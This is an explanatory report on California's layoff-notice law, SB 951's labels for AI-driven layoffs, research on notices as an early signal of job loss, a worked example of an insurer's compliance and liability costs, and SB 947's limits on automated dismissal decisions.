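It is much faster than the federal layoff estimates for states. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *State Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) announced that publication would change from monthly to annual, with the monthly figures for 2025 appearing together in July 2026. On the same timetable, California's layoff estimates for January 2026 would be about 18 months old when published.

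How much warning do real notices give the public? Money Tracker Daily's *California Layoffs (WARN Notices)* (2026), a copy of EDD's list, shows when the department processed each notice and when the job cuts take effect. Of 18 notices processed between 19 and 30 November, ten left at least 60 days and seven left 45 to 54. The last, for a Chevy's restaurant in Solano County, reached the list a day after the closing date. A short gap doesn't prove that an employer was late, because EDD may have received the notice some days before processing it. (One of the ten entries gives a layoff date of January 2026, ten months before the notice, presumably a slip for 2027.)

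### How well notices predict job losses

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland have done much of the research on layoff notices as an early warning. They built a database of notices going back to 1990 from state websites, requests to state officials and older records (Krolikowski, Lunsford and Yang, 2019, *Using Advance Layoff Notices as a Labor Market Indicator*).

Krolikowski and Lunsford (2024), in *Advance layoff notices and aggregate job loss*, added up the workers named in layoff notices and compared the totals with other measures of the job market. At the state level, the number of workers under notice rose before unemployment claims rose and before the unemployment rate and private employment changed. The totals also moved with two federal measures of layoffs but were available sooner.

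They then used a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts several measures at once from the past values of all of them. This tests whether the notices add information beyond measures such as past unemployment rates. Changes in the number of workers under notice still came before changes in unemployment and in the number of people leaving jobs.

In an earlier version of the research, *Advance Layoff Notices and Labor Market Forecasting*, Krolikowski and Lunsford (2020) found the strongest effects one and two months ahead, which is about what a 60-day rule would produce. Notices reflect decisions that employers have already made, so they can't show what employers will decide next year.

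The 2020 paper also combined the states' figures into a single national "WARN factor," which captures the movements the states share. Adding it substantially improved forecasts of changes in manufacturing employment in a test that used only the information available at the time of each forecast. This is good evidence that notices are useful, but it doesn't show that they can warn of AI layoffs in offices. The research also doesn't provide a threshold at which California should conclude that AI job losses have begun.

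The notices in the database also cover layoffs of every kind. SB 951's labels will start in January 2027, with no earlier labeled notices for comparison, and there may be few of them. EDD processed about 125 notices a month between July and November 2026. If one in 50 carried the label, the state would receive two or three labeled notices a month, and one large employer could double or halve the number of workers covered by those notices. It would take years to learn whether a rise in labeled notices predicts anything.

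### How many job losses the notices miss

The 622 layoff notices that California's EDD processed from 1 July to 30 November covered 32,963 workers, by Money Tracker Daily's count. That is fewer than the 37,990 initial claims for unemployment benefits that EDD processed in one sample week in July.

At July's pace, there would have been about 830,000 claims over the five months, and the notices would equal about 4 percent of them. Using June's sample week, which had 43,946 claims according to California EDD's *This month marks the lowest unemployment rate since May of 2024* (2026), would lower the figure to 3.4 percent. The comparison is also rough because claims aren't a count of layoffs, and some people under notice still had their jobs in November. Still, the data company Revelio Labs used a different method and got a similar result for the whole country, estimating that notices cover between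 1 and 6 percent of all layoffs.

Most of this gap is legal. For example, a company with several large California offices might use AI to take over 200 people's work. It could lay off 45 people in Fresno, 40 in San Diego and 35 in Oakland, stop using 50 freelancers, and leave 30 vacancies unfilled. It would owe no Cal-WARN notice, because no office reaches 50 layoffs and the law doesn't count freelancers or vacancies. A company with fewer than 75 people at a site owes no notice even if it replaces nearly all of them and keeps the site running.

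Remote work makes it harder to count layoffs under Cal-WARN because the law applies its threshold to an establishment, which works well when employees share a building. If an employer lays off 60 programmers who work from home in 30 towns, it has to decide which establishment they belong to, and it may argue that no establishment lost 50 people.

Some employers file notices for small cuts. Five notices from the University of Southern California, all processed on 25 November, cover 3 to 12 workers each, 42 in total. Closures have no minimum size, and one drug company's notice covers 15 people. So the list includes some cuts below the threshold of 50, but it isn't a reliable sample of them.

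Other employers don't file when they should. The 2003 figures from Congress's auditor imply that employers gave notice for about 36 percent of the events that seemed to require it. Those figures are too old to show how many California employers comply today, but they show that a legal duty to file doesn't guarantee a complete list. California EDD's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN)* asks employers that can't give 60 days' notice to file anyway and explain why, so some notices arrive too late to be a warning.

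Notices that cover only a small share of layoffs can still predict the direction of the total, as long as large and small layoffs rise and fall together. They tend to do so in a recession, when customers cut spending everywhere. AI might break this pattern if companies mostly use it to shrink teams by three or four people or to manage without freelancers. The Cleveland researchers' results would then be a poor guide to AI-driven job cuts.

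Unemployment claims have wider coverage than layoff notices, but they can become unreliable when job losses are rising fastest. Early in the pandemic, Hernandez-Murillo and Krolikowski (2020) warned in *Layoffs during the COVID-19 Pandemic* that processing delays, duplicate claims and fraud might be distorting the count. Notices would be a useful check on the tracker in another sudden shock.

### Hiring can fall before layoffs begin

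Not replacing workers who leave is the cheapest way for an employer to cut staff. It requires no notice or severance, and the company can start hiring again if the software doesn't work well enough. If 15 percent of a 100-person team leave every year and the company replaces nobody, 85 people remain after one year and 72 after two, a loss of 28 jobs without a layoff or a layoff notice.

Beginners lose the most because the jobs that disappear are the ones they would have applied for. When firms stop hiring, the number of young employees also falls quickly, since those already there grow older and nobody replaces them. Hyman and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen and the other by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, as evidence that entry-level employment is shrinking in occupations exposed to AI.

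They also cite strong evidence against a large effect. Humlum and Vestergaard used Danish administrative records and found that companies adopting AI did not significantly change their employment patterns. This result is important because the study compares employers by their actual use of AI, while most American studies rely on how exposed an occupation is to it. But Danish companies may behave differently from Californian ones, and the study dates from 2025, when AI could do much less. Yale's Budget Lab found no significant trend in the AI exposure of unemployed Americans, though an unemployment measure could easily miss graduates who stop looking for work or go back to college.

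The newest national evidence fits either view. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) finds no fall in total US payroll employment and no general decline across industries through the first quarter of 2026. But employment in computer systems design, the industry most directly exposed to large language models, has fallen since its peak in late 2022.

The paper also models how visible AI's effect should be by now. If AI had suddenly made work much more efficient, the hours employers pay for would have dropped by 4.6 percent within a year, and nothing like that has happened. If the same improvement spread over seven years, paid hours would fall at most 0.23 percent below their normal path, a change too small to detect in the data. For a rough sense of scale, 0.23 percent of California's 18.1 million payroll jobs is about 42,000, and the state lost 20,500 in July 2026 alone. A gradual loss could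 therefore go on for years without standing out in the total.

California's figures are similarly mixed. In July, California EDD reported the largest monthly job loss in professional and business services, 15,300 jobs, and attributed it mainly to computer system design and advertising. The information sector had lost 20,000 jobs in a year, nearly 4 percent. But total payroll employment had grown by 112,700 over the same year, and the unemployment rate was its lowest since February 2024.

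That low unemployment rate is less reassuring than it looks because the labor force, the people working or looking for work, shrank. The number of unemployed Californians fell by 88,800 in a year, but the number with jobs fell by 197,400 in the same household survey. Retirement and people moving away could explain this without AI. But someone who never finds a first job and stops looking would also lower the unemployment rate, and would never appear in the tracker.

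Statewide hiring shows no collapse so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that California employers hired 554,000 people in July 2025 and 581,000 in December, while job openings fell from 728,000 to 674,000. These totals combine restaurant staff with junior programmers, so they can't show whether hiring has fallen in particular occupations. Hiring by occupation and age would be a better early signal than layoff notices or unemployment claims. But it would produce more false alarms, because companies also stop hiring when interest rates rise or sales look weak, and hiring data don't show the reason.

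### What the state has published about early signals

Newsom's order called for a research review, due on 19 August, and summaries of business feedback. They could fill some of these gaps.

Neither the review nor the feedback had appeared in California EDD's *News and Announcements* by early December. The agencies may still have met their deadlines, because the review need not be public and the feedback may appear in EDD's monthly publication without a separate announcement. But employers and workers can't yet use the review to learn which signals the state trusts, or at what level it would act on them.

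In late summer, the Bureau of Labor Statistics released a grouping of occupations by AI exposure. EDD's director, Nancy Farias, responded that the department was working to combine California's employment data with measures like these (California EDD, *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*). If that work covers the number of people employed as well as those claiming benefits, it could detect the slow shrinking of junior teams that the tracker misses.

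### Does advance notice help workers?

The best evidence comes from Sweden. *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024) uses administrative records to study the effects of longer notice. Stockholm University summarized the main results under the title *Longer layoff notices boost job quality and cut unemployment, but hurt productivity* (2024).

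The benefit of notice depends on how well people can search for work while they still have a job. Suppose a worker needs 100 days of full-time searching to find a new job. With no notice, she is unemployed for 100 days. With 60 days' notice, she is unemployed for 40 days if searching while employed is just as effective, or 70 if her job leaves so little time that each day of searching counts for half. Cederlöf and colleagues found that searching while employed was more effective than searching while unemployed. Employers may prefer applicants who still have jobs, and someone still earning a wage can turn down a bad offer.

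The researchers also separated the effect of notice from that of severance pay, the lump sum that some employers give departing workers. The improvements came entirely from the longer notice. Larger severance payments delayed people's return to work and had no effect on their wages. In his order, Newsom also asks agencies to look at severance. Severance helps people who have lost an income, but the Swedish results suggest that it can't replace time on the payroll for finding the next job.

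Notice is costly for employers because workers who know they are leaving become less productive, and the company has to keep them in jobs it wanted to end sooner. If output fell by a tenth during a 60-day notice period, the employer would lose the equivalent of six days' work from each person. *Mandatory Advance Notice of Layoff*, an earlier version of the research, found that some employers and workers avoid these losses by agreeing on severance in place of notice. Such a deal may suit both sides, but it gives up the time that helps people find work. Cederlöf and colleagues conclude that the production gains from better job matches seem to outweigh the losses.

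American evidence is harder to interpret. *Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity* (2023), which examines how quickly laid-off Americans leave unemployment after different lengths of notice, points out that federal law covers only larger layoffs at larger employers. Workers who get long notice may therefore differ from those who don't in their skills or in how many former colleagues compete for the same openings. A simple comparison of the two groups would mix those differences with the effect of the notice itself.

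The Swedish findings probably apply to California in direction but not in size. Sweden has different unions, benefits and hiring practices, and the study estimates the value of longer notice, while California's period stays at 60 days. Notice is more valuable in California in one respect, because unemployment benefits are capped at $450 a week. A programmer who earns $2,000 a week receives about $13,000 more during 60 days on the payroll than she would on benefits. Notice also gives officials time to organize help, although the help can be modest. California is providing $500,000 for training, career counseling and job placement for more than 500 people laid off from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, or less than $1,000 each.

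AI could make the same 60 days of notice less useful. A support agent who loses her job because her company lost a client can apply to its competitors. If those competitors are installing the same chatbot, she may need to change occupation, and two months is a short time to retrain. She could at least learn this from SB 951's label before she spends the notice period applying for jobs that are about to disappear.

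## What should an employer do, and what does a mistake cost?

Under California law, most of what an employer can owe for a faulty layoff notice depends on how late the notice is. An employer that gives 20 days' notice instead of 60 can owe each worker several weeks' pay. Leaving AI's role out of a notice given the full 60 days ahead also breaks the law, but the employer may owe nothing.

Executive Order N-6-26 puts no new duties on private employers (Burns, 2026, *Is California reimagining WARN for the AI era?*). Cal-WARN already applies to them, and SB 951 requires more information in the notices they send from 1 January 2027.

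Some advice from before September 2026 is out of date. Burns, a lawyer who advises employers, suggested in August that companies record who developed, sold or leased their AI systems, because the June draft of SB 951 would have made them name those firms in the notice. The final law doesn't require this, and it doesn't require employers to state whether retraining is available or to justify any dismissal during the notice period.

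### From the decision to the notice

Suppose an insurer has 400 employees at an office in Stockton and plans to lay off 120 of them on 30 June 2027. Six supervisors and 64 of the office's 90 claims examiners will lose their jobs because software has taken over most claims processing. The other 50 layoffs are in sales, because the company has dropped a line of policies. All 120 have worked there for more than a year.

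The insurer should answer these questions in order:

| Question | The insurer's answer | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Is the site covered? | Yes, it has 400 people | Payroll for the past 12 months |
| Is the event covered? | Yes, 120 layoffs within 30 days | Every layoff at the site, with dates and length of service |
| Did automation cause it, wholly or in substantial part? | Yes, it accounts for 70 of the 120 layoffs | The business case for the software, staffing plans, claims handled per person |
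| Which jobs and functions? | 64 examiners and six supervisors; reading claims, checking coverage, calculating payments | Job descriptions, a list of tasks before and after |
| Which type of technology? | A document-reading system based on a large language model, and a payment calculator that follows fixed rules | The contract or a technical description |
| Who receives the notice, and when? | The 120 workers, EDD, the local workforce board, and the chief elected officials of Stockton and San Joaquin County, by 1 May 2027 | Dated copies and proof of delivery |

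If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the company owes no Cal-WARN notice. EDD's checklist starts with the same two tests. A parent company should apply them too, because under the final text in GovBuddy, it counts as an employer at any covered site that its subsidiary directly owns and operates.

The insurer should also check federal law. Its 120 layoffs are 30 percent of the workforce, below the federal threshold of 33 percent, so it probably owes no federal notice unless it has shut down an operating unit. It must still include the federal items in its California notice.

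The third question takes the most judgment. In August RCRC, an association of rural counties, objected that the word "substantial" was undefined, but the word stayed in the final law. The insurer's case is easy because automation accounts for 58 percent of the layoffs. In a closer case, including the AI details would be safer, because Cal-WARN has no penalty for disclosing too much.

The supervisors are a less straightforward case because the software doesn't do their work. They lose their jobs because they have fewer people to supervise. SB 951 calls for the number of layoffs "substantially due" to automation, so the insurer should count the supervisors.

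The AI part of its notice could read:

> **This notice is for a technology displacement**
>
> Automation is a substantial cause of 70 of the 120 layoffs at our Stockton office. The 70 are 64 claims examiners and six claims supervisors. Software will read claim forms, check them against the customer's policy and calculate payments. It will also assign claims, which supervisors used to do. We use a document-reading system based on a large language model, and a payment calculator that follows fixed rules.

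The rest of the notice lists the 50 sales jobs and includes the usual contents, including the information about local services and food assistance that EDD describes.

### Records that support either answer

The most persuasive records are those the company made before it decided on the layoffs. A business case for new software often includes an estimate of how many jobs it will eliminate. If the insurer's managers approved the system because it would eliminate 70 jobs, and the notice then doesn't mention automation, a lawyer for the workers will start with the business case.

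An employer that thinks automation was a minor cause needs evidence of the main one, such as a canceled contract, falling sales or an instruction to cut the budget. It should also record what happened to the work. The insurer's sales jobs ended because it stopped selling certain policies, and no software sells them now. The insurer would find it harder to defend calling automation a minor cause if its remaining sales staff were using an AI assistant to handle as many customers as the full team had. Comparing customers per employee before and after the change would then help show how much the assistant contributed.

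The company should write down its reasoning even if it decides not to use the label. Section 1406 allows the Labor Commissioner to examine an employer's books and records in a Cal-WARN investigation (Justia, *2009 California Labor Code*, 2009). An explanation written and dated in April is better evidence than one managers write after someone complains.

### The cost of giving 20 days' notice

Suppose the insurer sends its notice on 10 June, 20 days before the jobs end. The notice is 40 days short of the required 60. According to CalChamber's *Penalties for violating the WARN Act*, 20 days' notice leaves an employer liable for the other 40 days.

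Each worker can claim back pay and the cost of lost benefits for those 40 days. Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1402*, the daily rate for back pay is the worker's final rate or their average over the last three years, whichever is higher. Someone who recently took a pay cut may therefore get more than their final rate.

Liability stops at 60 days or half the number of days the person worked for the employer, whichever is smaller. The second limit will rarely matter, because a person needs six months of service to count as an employee under Cal-WARN, and half of that is about 90 days.

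Section 1402 doesn't specify whether "days" of back pay are working days or calendar days. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about the same question under the federal act. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, chose working days in *Burns v. Stone Forest Industries* (1998), while the Third Circuit chose calendar days in *United Steelworkers v. North Star Steel* (1993). Neither ruling binds a California court interpreting Cal-WARN. Working days seem the better reading because back pay normally replaces what a person would have earned, which for the insurer's examiners doesn't include pay for Sundays.

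The table assumes everyone earns $240 per working day, works Monday to Friday, and has benefits that cost the company $50 per calendar day. With full notice from 10 June, the jobs would have lasted until 9 August. The 40 missing days of notice therefore run from 1 July to 9 August and include 28 working days.

| | Counting working days | Counting calendar days |
|---|---|---|
| Days of back pay | 28 | 40 |
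| Back pay per worker | $6,720 | $9,600 |
| Back pay for 120 workers | $806,400 | $1,152,000 |
| Benefits for 120 workers, 40 days at $50 | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Maximum civil penalty, 40 days at $500 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,066,400** | **$1,412,000** |

Under section 1404, a court can also order the employer to pay reasonable attorney's fees to a plaintiff who wins. That section doesn't provide for fees to an employer who wins.

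These amounts are the same whether or not AI caused the job cut, so the 50 sales staff can claim as much as the 70 people whose work the software now does.

#### Ways to reduce the bill

The insurer could avoid the violation by keeping everyone employed until 9 August. It would pay roughly the same wages and benefits as in the working-day column, but it would get some work in return and give nobody grounds to sue. If it has already sent people home, it can keep them on the payroll, because wages paid during the missing 40 days reduce what it owes.

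Severance is a less reliable offset. Seyfarth Shaw lists separation pay as one, but under the statute a payment to a worker counts only if it is "voluntary and unconditional" and not legally required. Many employers pay severance only to workers who sign away their right to sue, which makes the payment conditional. Severance guaranteed by a union contract doesn't qualify either. Health insurance premiums the company keeps paying for the violation period do count.

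The civil penalty is the smallest item in the table, and the insurer may be able to avoid it. Under section 1403, in FindLaw, the penalty applies when an employer fails to notify the officials, not the workers. The employer doesn't owe it if it pays the workers everything they are due within three weeks of the date it "orders" the layoff. The section doesn't specify whether that is the date of the decision or the date the jobs end, but section 1401 requires notice 60 days before an order "takes effect," so the order seems to come before the jobs end. If the insurer ordered the layoff on 10 June, it would have to pay by 1 July, the day after the jobs ended. Seyfarth Shaw instead counts three weeks from "the triggering event," which could give the company until 21 July, but paying by 1 July is safer.

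An employer that makes an honest mistake may still owe most of the money. Section 1405 lets a court reduce "any penalty" if the employer investigated reasonably and in good faith and had reasonable grounds to think it was complying. In Cal-WARN, "penalty" describes the $500 a day, while section 1402 makes the employer "liable" for back pay. If a court reads the words that way, good faith can reduce the $20,000 penalty but not the rest. The federal act expressly lets a judge reduce back pay too.

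Section 1407 (Justia) bars the state from denying or reducing workers' unemployment benefits because they received money for a notice violation.

### When the notice is on time but leaves out AI

If the insurer instead sends its notice on 30 April with all the ordinary details but doesn't mention the software, it violates section 1401(d), which lists what the employer "shall" include. It is unsettled whether anyone can make the insurer pay for that violation, and no court has had a chance to decide because the rule doesn't apply until January.

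The statute's wording favors the employer because neither the back-pay rule nor the civil penalty mentions subdivision (d), which contains the AI details. The back-pay rule, as published on Public.Law, covers employers that don't give workers the notice described in section 1401(a)(1), and the civil penalty refers to section 1401(a)(2). Those paragraphs specify who must get notice 60 days ahead. SB 951 amended section 1401 but left sections 1402 to 1406 unchanged.

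Workers could answer that a letter without the required contents isn't the notice the law requires, because otherwise an employer could write "we are laying you off in 60 days" and ignore the rest of section 1401 without penalty. That argument is good when a letter is too short for anyone to act on, but weaker here, because the workers were told their last day, kept their pay for 60 days and lacked only the explanation.

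Federal law on defective notices offers some guidance because Cal-WARN adopts the federal requirements for what a notice must contain. The federal regulations don't treat minor, inadvertent errors as violations. But omitting required contents can be expensive. In *Childress v. Darby Lumber* (2004), the Ninth Circuit refused to let an employer rely on two exceptions that allow a shorter notice period because its notice didn't briefly explain why the period was short. The federal act makes that explanation a condition of giving less than 60 days' notice, whereas SB 951 doesn't make the AI details a condition of anything, so *Childress* is only partly helpful to the insurer's workers.

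If a court treated the incomplete notice as no notice, the insurer would face 60 days of liability. On the same assumptions and counting 42 working days, that comes to about $1.6 million: $1,209,600 in back pay, $360,000 in benefits and up to $30,000 in penalties. This outcome seems unlikely because the omission didn't shorten the workers' notice, but including the one missing paragraph would avoid the risk.

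#### Who could enforce the AI rule

Under section 1404, workers, unions and local governments can sue on behalf of themselves or others in the same position to "establish liability". They would have to persuade a court that leaving out the AI details creates liability.

The Labor Commissioner would have had clearer powers under an earlier version of the bill. The text that the Assembly privacy committee proposed in July let the commissioner enforce all the notice requirements in section 1401, issue citations and order temporary relief during an investigation. Successive summaries of the bill in CalMatters show that legislators removed those powers before the final version. Their removal makes it harder to argue that the Legislature meant the commissioner to fine employers for incomplete notices. But legislators may have dropped the powers to save money or win votes, so the removal doesn't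 prove that they wanted the rule to have no remedy.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 951 partly because of potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Whether violating the disclosure rule can lead to penalties now depends on how courts interpret the old penalty sections.

Other state laws might fill the gap. The Private Attorneys General Act lets workers sue for penalties over many Labor Code violations, but it excludes most notice and reporting requirements. The attorney general and district attorneys could try suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If each of the 120 letters counted as a separate violation, the insurer's maximum penalty would be $300,000. A prosecutor would probably bring such a case only against an employer that deliberately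 hid AI's role.

A false statement is riskier than an omission. A notice without the label can still be accurate, but if the insurer wrote that it laid off the 64 examiners because of "falling sales", workers could use that false statement against it in other lawsuits.

An employer that finds a mistake should send a corrected notice to everyone who received the first one. SB 951 doesn't specify whether a correction restarts the 60 days. A correction probably doesn't restart them if the first notice gave the correct layoff date, because that notice already told workers when their jobs would end.

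### Conflicts with investors, suppliers and unions

Once a company files a notice, others can compare it with the company's other statements. According to unions quoted by the Assembly privacy committee, Salesforce laid off 4,000 customer support staff and said that AI did up to half of the company's work. A California employer that made a similar statement in 2027 would struggle to explain why its notice lacked the AI label. Amazon said its 16,000 layoffs in January 2026 were meant to speed up decisions, and that explanation alone would not call for the label.

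Overstating AI's role to investors is also a problem. If the insurer told them that AI had eliminated 120 jobs but reported 70 in its notice, they could ask whether the company had exaggerated what its software could do. The simplest precaution is for one person to check the notice, the press release and the earnings-call script against the same figures before any of them goes out.

Trade secrets are less of a problem than under the earlier drafts, because a description such as "a document-reading system based on a large language model" reveals little to a competitor. But SB 951 has no exception for trade secrets, so the company must include the job functions even if it considers its use of AI confidential.

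Contracts with software suppliers often contain confidentiality clauses, which usually allow disclosures that the law requires. That exception may not cover an employer that names the product voluntarily. An employer should check its current contract before naming the product, and check the confidentiality terms of any new contract before signing it.

Attributing the layoffs to automation also isn't enough to defend against a discrimination claim. The insurer can explain why it needs fewer examiners, but it must also be able to explain how it chose the 26 of 90 who are staying. If most of the 64 who are leaving are over 50 and most of those staying are younger, automation doesn't explain the age difference. The company should compare the two groups before it sends the notice and keep the selection criteria with its other records.

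An employer with a unionized workforce should tell the union about the plan before sending the notice. Federal labor law generally requires private employers to bargain at least over the effects of a layoff, such as severance and the order in which people leave. A union contract may also require earlier notice of new technology, and SB 951 doesn't shorten that notice period. If the notice describes every detail as final before talks have begun, the union may cite it as evidence that the company never intended to bargain.

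### Senate Bill 947: when software chooses whom to dismiss

Senate Bill 947 (SB 947) applies when an employer uses an automated system to decide whether to discipline or dismiss a person, whatever the reason, unlike SB 951, which covers jobs replaced by technology.

It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), a law firm's summary. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, describe its main rules, as the Legislature passed them:

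- An employer may not rely solely on an automated system for a disciplinary or termination decision.
- If it relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the result.
- The employer must then notify the employee that it used the system and, if asked, describe the employee data behind the decision.
- It may not use such a system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then act against them for it.

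Tobey and colleagues write that no other US state has banned sole reliance on automated systems for these decisions. Employment Practices Solutions says the reviewer must use information from outside the system. A manager who only reads the software's score and approves it doesn't meet that requirement.

Suppose the insurer postponed its layoffs and, in July 2027, used software that scored all 90 examiners on speed and accuracy to choose the 64 it would dismiss. A manager would have to check the scores against other information, such as supervisors' reviews or a sample of each person's work. The manager might find that one examiner looked slow because she handled the most complicated claims. The employer would also have to tell the people it dismissed that it had relied on the software.

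This assumes that choosing people for a layoff counts as a "termination decision" under SB 947. The assumption is sensible because the choice ends their employment.

An employer that buys its scoring system from an outside company is still responsible for the outcome, the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella, even though courts are letting claims against software vendors go forward, as in a case involving Workday. He considers human review crucial when the decision is to fire someone.

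An employer may have to follow both laws, one of them or neither. If the insurer dismissed all 90 examiners and replaced them with software, it would need the AI label, but a manager would have no selection to review. If a shop let an automated system fire one cashier for lateness, it would owe no layoff notice but would violate SB 947.
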